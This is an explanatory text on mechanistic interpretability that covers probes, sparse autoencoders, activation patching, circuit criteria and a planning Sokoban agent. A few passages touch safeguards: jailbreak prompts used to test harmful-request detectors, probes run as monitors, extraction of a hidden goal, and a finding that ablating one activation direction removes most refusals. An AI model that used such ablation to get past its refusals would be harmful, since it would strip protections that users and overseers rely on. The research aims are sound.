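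A network can also have more than one way to reach an answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the Othello network often had the right set of legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the network may be using a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the shortcut doesn't seem to have replaced that representation.

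*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found similar evidence in language models. It ranked features by how heavily a probe relied on them, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between answering true and false. Many of the features the probe relied on most were not the ones that most affected the answer, although some ranked high on both lists.

A maze agent might likewise register the colour of the walls without using it to choose a route. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, and the black and white labels in Othello illustrate this.

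### Building a dictionary of features

With a probe, the researcher has to think of the right property first. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns the activations $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the space of activations, and together these directions form the dictionary. It is usually several times larger than the number of activations. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average of

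$$\|h-Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

over a large collection of inputs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, which penalises the autoencoder for using more features than it needs. The directions have length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

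For example, in the two neurons from the first section that stored red, green and blue, green at full strength produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). If the dictionary contains the three colour directions, strengths of 0 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue rebuild these activations exactly. So do strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for the first description and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only green.

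The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of features. For example, lowering the strength of green from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features for each input, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

A trained dictionary often contains tens of thousands of unlabelled directions, so researchers use a language model to label them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, described the usual procedure in 2025. Researchers give the model passages where a feature is strongly active, weakly active or silent, and the model writes a description of what activates the feature. It then uses the description to estimate the feature's activity on unlabelled passages. The correlation between these estimates and the true values is the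 feature's interpretability score. A plain average over the dictionary can mislead, because a few unintelligible features may be active on a large share of text. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating an average that weights each score by how often the feature is active.

### Where dictionaries go wrong

Barez and colleagues list several recurring faults. *Dead features* rarely or never activate, and can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. *Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. This can help, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for river banks and one for investment banks, but it can also produce detectors for single words that carry little meaning.

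*Feature absorption* is more troublesome for safety work. A feature for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. Because the description "begins with S" looks right on every passage where the feature is active, the gaps are easy to miss. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own feature.

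Two dictionaries trained on the same activations with different random seeds often share fewer than half their features. Common and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. If a claim about an agent rests on one rare feature, training a second dictionary would be a sensible way to check whether the feature recurs.

Many different dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

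The Othello network allows a similar check, since researchers know what the board features should be. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues, whose sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 such features. Cao and colleagues could read the board from newer dictionaries. They also built a detector for illegal moves that needs no labelled examples. Its AUROC rose from about 0.68 on the raw activations to about 0.75 with the best of eight designs, which still leaves a lot of overlap between legal and illegal moves.

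### Probes against dictionaries

Smith and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data and therefore work better on unfamiliar requests. The test set came from different sources and included new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

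An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the originals.

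Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was a little unfair to the dictionaries. While inspecting features, they noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned those differences. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent for a dictionary to find.

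One task is weak evidence, but other groups got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on many datasets. Dictionaries rarely did better, mainly when many training labels were wrong or possibly when there were few examples. Simpler methods also did about as well at finding faults in the datasets. The DeepMind team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them.

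Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) still calls dictionaries a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for. Its examples are extracting a model's hidden goal and finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a labelled dataset instead. Barez and colleagues give much the same advice.

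A researcher who wants to know whether a maze agent tracks the exit should label the exits and train a linear probe on the agent's activations. Linear probes take so little compute that developers can also run them as monitors while an agent works. If the researcher doesn't know why the agent avoids certain corridors, she could look at which dictionary features become active there, or use one of the newer tools that describe activations in words. Once she has a candidate, such as "this corridor has a dead end", she can label new mazes and train a probe for it.

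## Tracing a circuit and testing it by intervention

Suppose the new probe works, and the researcher can read "this corridor has a dead end" from the maze agent's activations. She still doesn't know how the network computes this, or how the result affects the agent's choice of corridor. To find out, she has to trace a circuit. She chooses a behaviour and two inputs that produce different versions of it, and measures how far the outputs differ. Then she replaces or removes parts of the computation to see which parts account for the difference, and maps the connections between them. If her account is right, she should be able to use it to predict the effects of interventions she hasn't tried.

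In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how it does the name task described in the first section, where Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary". The model is tiny by today's standards, but later work still uses their methods and criteria.

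### The contrast and the score

Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour as the score the network gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". These scores are called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

For comparison, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice and none is the right answer. Ideally the two inputs differ only in what the researcher wants to study, because any other difference will also affect the results. Gao and Gao (2026) are particularly careful about this in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, where they study how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples. In a typical prompt, pleasant sentences are labeled "foo" and complaints "bar", and the model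 has to label one more sentence. They pair each prompt with another that matches it token for token except in one place. Replacing one example with a sentence of the opposite kind lowered the model's preference for the right label by 2.87, measured as a difference in log-probability. Replacing it with another sentence of the same kind and length, which shouldn't matter, changed the preference by only 0.08.

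### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher records some activations during one run, copies them into the same place in another run, and lets the network finish. Suppose the difference in scores is 3 on the original sentence (the clean run) and −1 on the contrasting one (the corrupted run). She copies one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 2.2. The patch has recovered 80% of the original difference:

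$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2.2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=\frac{3.2}{4}=0.8$$

If the same information passes through three heads in turn, patching any one of them may recover 80%. The percentages for different heads can therefore add up to far more than 100, so a head's percentage isn't its share of the computation.

The measured recovery also depends on the scale. If the two names were the only options, differences of 3, −1 and 2.2 would give "Mary" probabilities of 95%, 27% and 90%. Measured in probability, the same patch recovers 92%. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure such as the difference in logits, because most effects add up on that scale.

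Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. The two tests can give opposite results. If two heads can each supply the name on their own, restoring one brings back the answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the network needs both heads, corrupting one removes the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

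Some patches would succeed in any transformer, so they reveal little about the circuit. Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied all the attention keys and values at the label positions into a run on the original prompt. The answer changed exactly as it does when the model reads the exchanged prompt, which was guaranteed because the two prompts differ only at those positions. Patching only some of these keys and values was more informative. In Qwen3-4B, the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 alone carried 86% of the effect. When Gao and Gao instead changed an example's sentence and kept its label, the keys in those layers carried 82% of the effect (2.35 of 2.87). So each label position holds both the label and the kind of sentence before it, and later heads use the kind of sentence to look up the label.

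### Ablation, steering and the logit lens

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which may be far from its usual values. Later layers may rely on the average output, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the behaviour. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs. If a head's output always indicates that a name is coming and also which name, the average keeps the information that a name is coming but erases which one. Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

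Removing almost anything from a network may do some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. Gao and Gao compared each set of heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Removing six heads that seemed to write the sentence's type into the label positions had no more effect than removing six random heads. About twenty heads did this work together, and none accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

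Steering adds a direction to the activations, as in the edits to the Othello board. Steering hard enough can almost always change a network's behaviour, and some experiments multiply a feature by up to 15 (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). Gao and Gao instead steered at the strength the model itself uses, which they measured from the difference between twins. They also compared each direction with a random one of the same length.

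The logit lens shows what an intermediate layer contains without changing anything. It multiplies the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the network uses at the end to score tokens. The product $W_U h_\ell$ shows which tokens the network would favour if it stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model reading "A B C A B", in which C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer. Middle layers may store information in a different format from the final layer, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Neither version shows that the network uses the tokens that appear.

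An example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates the difference. Two features were active when a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both looked like features for green, judging by the logit lens and the passages that activated them most. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers then examined which later features each one influenced and found that the second mainly fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes. This suggested that it should matter for a question about such codes. When they asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

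### Mapping the connections

Patching a head's output can affect everything after it, so it doesn't show which later components use that output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces the output only where it enters a chosen destination. They traced the circuit backwards from the final scores.

Three late heads strongly favoured the right name. They attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. Path patching then identified four heads that influence the queries of these three, turning their attention away from "John". Those four depend on heads that detect that "John" has appeared before. The full circuit has 26 heads and carries out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

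If this is right, repeating "Mary" should make the model rank the wrong name above the right one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" and found that GPT-2 then did so 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead gave 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. The prediction was correct, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

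Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and Barez and colleagues describe several automatic methods. One method patches connections individually, starting from the output, and discards those with little effect. Another, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from just two forward passes and one backward pass. It may miss effects that arise only when several connections change together. Attribution graphs extend the approach and trace features through a language model on a single prompt.

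### An early circuit: the induction head

The heads that detect the second "John" include two induction heads. Elhage and colleagues discovered this type of head in 2021 in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, and it is still the standard small example of a circuit.

Suppose the text is "Anna Berg laughed. Anna", with each word as one token. The network should predict "Berg", and does so in two steps:

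1. A head in the first layer copies information about each word into the vector of the next word. The vector for "Berg" now contains the information that "Anna" came before it.
2. At the second "Anna", the induction head's query matches the key of any word that followed "Anna" earlier. The head therefore attends to "Berg", copies it, and raises its score.

The induction head could not find "Berg" without the copying in the first layer. The procedure works for any pair of words, so the name doesn't need to have appeared in the training data.

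*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads as attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and that raise the score of the token they attend to. Researchers can test for them with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of real text doesn't help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ran this test on Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. About 3% of them gave at least 0.3 of their attention, on average, to the right tokens, and the highest averages reached 0.98.

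The 2022 paper argued that induction heads play a major part in how language models learn from their prompts in general, but later work has complicated this claim. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole meaningful units instead of single tokens. With the ordinary induction heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. In GPT-2's name circuit, the induction heads mainly convey the position of the first "John" and don't supply the answer. So recognising a familiar type of head in a new network is a good start, but a researcher still has to test what it does there.

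### An early circuit: addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained in unusual detail a complete routine learned by a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. One could do this by turning a hand forward by the first number, then by the second, and reading where it stops. The network does something similar with five hands that turn at different speeds.

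It represents each input $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ sets the speed of hand $k$. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the standard identities for the sum of two angles, here $\theta=w_k a$ and $\varphi=w_k b$:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos\theta\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi)=\sin\theta\cos\varphi+\cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

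The result is the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, the total turn of hand $k$.

The final step scores every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. Each cosine is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. One speed would not be enough in practice. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is nearly a full turn of 113. With $k=35$, the cosine for the same wrong answer is −0.99. Only the correct answer does well at all five speeds.

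Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in four ways. The weights encoding the inputs contained only six substantial frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading from the MLP to the output were almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The activity along these directions matched the sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, which explained over 90% of the variance. Finally, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed simple formulas in a single frequency.

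The fourth test was ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its error (measured as loss) by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing at random.

Nanda and colleagues could then watch the routine form during training by tracking the five frequencies. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it did poorly on new sums until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy rose sharply. The general method developed gradually in between. Performance on both old and new sums barely changed during those thousands of passes, so an ordinary test would not have detected the method forming.

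This is about as strong as evidence for a learned routine gets. But it took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task, and Zhong and colleagues later showed that the same architecture can learn to add in other ways.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Few circuits in larger models are as tidy, so researchers need to measure how well a proposed circuit accounts for the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let $F(M)$ be the average difference in scores for the whole model, and $F(C)$ the same average for the circuit alone, with everything outside it mean-ablated.

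A circuit is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the model, meaning that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For the name circuit, this difference was 0.46. The model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* means that the circuit includes all the components the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one copy would be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removed that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would carry on. A complete circuit should therefore keep matching the model after the removal of any set $K$ of its own components:

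$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

A *minimal* circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives clearly different performance from removing $K$ alone.

The name circuit did well on most of these tests. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. A simpler version of the circuit was at least as faithful, scoring within 0.1 of the model, but random removals showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed the random removal test, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst possible removal, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original score. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and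 typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

These scores also hold only for the inputs used to measure them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports one test on GPT-2 of a circuit found automatically from sentences about two people. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on such sentences, which is poor, and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

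Even for a fixed type of input, a score from a limited sample may be wrong. A study by He and colleagues examined claims of the form "at most two heads are enough to switch the answer 90% of the time". When they relied on estimates from 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they accepted them 16% of the time. They propose a test that continues until the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, such as 5%. Using this test, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

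They applied the same test to a safety mechanism. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to confirm that removing a single direction from the activations stops the model from refusing most harmful requests. Removing it cut refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. One example can show that a small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires checking every smaller set, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions for pairs of heads.

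### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the formal theory of claims that a network implements an algorithm, which go beyond claims about which components matter. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables and matches each variable to some of the network's activations. If the network implements the algorithm, changing a variable should have the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the activations.

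To test this, she copies the activations $H$ assigned to a variable $V$ from a run on one input, $x'$, into a run on another, $x$. The network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ should agree:

$$N(x;\,H\leftarrow H(x'))=A(x;\,V\leftarrow V(x'))$$

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it should store 1 + 2 = 3 and output 6. Given 4, 5 and 7, it should store 4 + 5 = 9. Copying the activations thought to hold this sum from the second run into the first should produce 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations hold the sum of the last two numbers, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13, and if the network doesn't use them, the output will still be 6. The proportion of such swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

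The maze program that runs breadth-first search would pass this kind of test. Its variables are the distances it writes on the squares, and replacing them with distances from another maze would make it move in the direction that the algorithm predicts.

In a trained network, a variable may lie along a direction that nobody knows in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, which Grant and colleagues describe, learns such directions. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until the swaps have the predicted effects. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the full theory requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, as well as to achieve high accuracy on these swaps.

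### A wider set of tests

Different studies use different measures, and many report only the favourable ones. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions. Their "completeness" is broader than Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method assigns match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
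| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance without them, performance with them alone, and effects on other behaviours |
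| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in how well people predict the model's behaviour |

An investigator following this framework would first specify the behaviour, the layers and what counts as success. She would then choose baselines such as random directions or single neurons, repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, and report results on all five dimensions, including failures. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that studies with human subjects are expensive. For a claim about an agent's routine, causal validity and stability matter most, because an explanation that people find easy to use can still be false.

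### Pushing a network into unnatural states

Interventions can produce activations that never occur on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give the example of a category whose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found that three common techniques, including distributed alignment search and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, moved language models' activations away from their natural range.

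This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. But it may activate pathways that normally do nothing. The network may then produce the predicted output for the wrong reason, or behave differently in a way the experiment doesn't measure.

Researchers can look for the problem by comparing the altered activations with natural ones and checking whether the result depends on the type of ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corrupted input and measure could change the conclusions. It recommends creating the corrupted input by replacing words with similar ones. Mean ablation and steering at natural strength also help. Grant and colleagues modified distributed alignment search to penalize activations that stray from natural ones. This reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the interventions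 less accurate, though they describe it as a first step.

### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, expecting the circuit to fail. The difference in scores fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contributed little, copied the name instead. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups, but they didn't test this.

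An ablation with little effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A researcher who removed an agent's planning circuit and saw it play as before might wrongly conclude that it never planned. Repeating the path patching after the ablation, as Wang and colleagues did, reveals components whose direct effect has grown. Ablating whole groups of components together also helps. Researchers can also hold later components at their original values while changing an earlier one, as Gao and Gao did in some experiments, so that the later ones cannot change in response.

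### Effects through unused pathways

A patch along a single direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this illusion arises. A component with two activations is enough to illustrate it. Suppose the first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Now the researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

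$$(-1,0)+\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second activation is now 1, and the output changes. But copying *both* activations from A gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output. Patching $v$ created a signal that the network never uses by itself, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the information that distinguishes A from B.

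Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2's name task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although the layer plays almost no part in the circuit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching that direction reduced the difference in scores by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and that directions found this way are useful for predicting and controlling a model. This is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what an agent computes when nobody is intervening.

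Comparing each direction with a patch of the whole component is a sensible precaution, but a mismatch is a warning and doesn't prove that the direction is an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that had a larger effect than patching everything at that point, and they validated this direction with further experiments on the mechanism. To find out whether a direction is an illusion, a researcher also has to check that it varies on natural inputs, that earlier components write to it and that later ones read it.

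### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an intervention with none of these faults may leave several explanations possible. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR ("one or the other, but not both"). XOR can be broken into simpler logical steps in different ways. One way is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and accept either.

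The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 assignments of their variables to neurons. In further experiments, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

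XOR has only four possible inputs, so rival explanations have few chances to make different predictions, and a richer task might rule more of them out. Networks trained on several logical functions at once did have fewer valid explanations, though the number stopped falling at about four functions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

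Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since rival circuits may differ by a single neuron. Stricter criteria would help, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. The researcher's freedom in matching variables to activations also matters. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear mapping can align any algorithm with a network. A match is stronger evidence when the mapping is simple, fixed in advance and tested on new inputs.

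Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose. If all the surviving explanations of a maze agent include a step that compares the consequences of different routes, an investigator can conclude that the agent makes such comparisons, even if she doesn't know which neurons are involved. If one of the explanations is just a list of memorised turns, she can't yet say that the agent plans.

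## A worked case: the Sokoban player that plans

An agent that plays Sokoban is the case in which researchers have come closest to ruling out a list of memorised turns. They first noticed that the agent behaved as if it planned, then used probes to read its plans, and later worked out from its weights how it builds and discards those plans. Their account of its planning routine is the most complete so far for a trained agent, although it has gaps.

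### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. The player pushes a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In most of the experiments below, the agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

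Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the network, which they called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to find out whether an agent could learn to plan without any machinery built for planning (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). Their best version has three layers, each with 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid of activations with one number for each square of the board, so the network keeps 96 numbers per square.

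A layer updates its channels with *kernels*, 3-by-3 grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Each square's new values therefore depend mainly on that square and its eight neighbours, although a pooled summary of the whole board also reaches every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its activations from one tick to the next and from one move to the next. A final block of ordinary layers turns the activations into probabilities for the four moves. The copy that later researchers examined most closely has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in that final block.

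### Clues from its behaviour

After a billion steps of training, the DRC network of Guez and colleagues solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Two networks built to imitate planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, yet its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. The experimenters also gave it extra time to compute by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

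In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and looked at where the extra time helped. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it solved only with those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The delay seems to have stopped it from committing to a first move that looked good.

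The agent also gives itself extra time to plan. In some levels it walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, mostly starting within the first five steps. If the agent paces in order to plan, it should pace less when it is given extra time before it moves. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more.

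The researchers then retrained the agent with the option of standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on the two stayed about the same. Training evidently rewarded most of the circling, though a few instances may be accidents.

### Reading the plan

None of this behaviour proves that the agent plans, so researchers had to look inside. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC agent and probed it for two properties of each square:

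- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes took only the 32 activations at a single square as input and had 160 weights, so they had little capacity to compute the route themselves. They did far better than probes given the raw observation of the same square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the raw-observation probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. So the network had already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerned.

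When the probes' readings are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The readings often contain small errors, such as a missing arrow, particularly in the agent's own route between pushes. Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the first path took a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the agent from reaching the squares it needed next, and over the following ticks the path changed to a longer route that worked. The arrows also changed when the experimenters made a wall appear across a planned route.

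These examples are selected, and many come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, but a measurement over 1,000 episodes supports them. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, its plan matched its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. During the first 50 million steps of training, the agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could read its plans well.

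The same kind of probe helps explain the pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues scored how well the plan predicted later box movements using F1, which penalises both missed and falsely predicted moves. At the start of a pacing cycle the score averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same moment in episodes where the agent wasn't pacing. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 otherwise. The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

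### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The edits targeted the agent's path in some levels and a box's path in others. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

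| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe's directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

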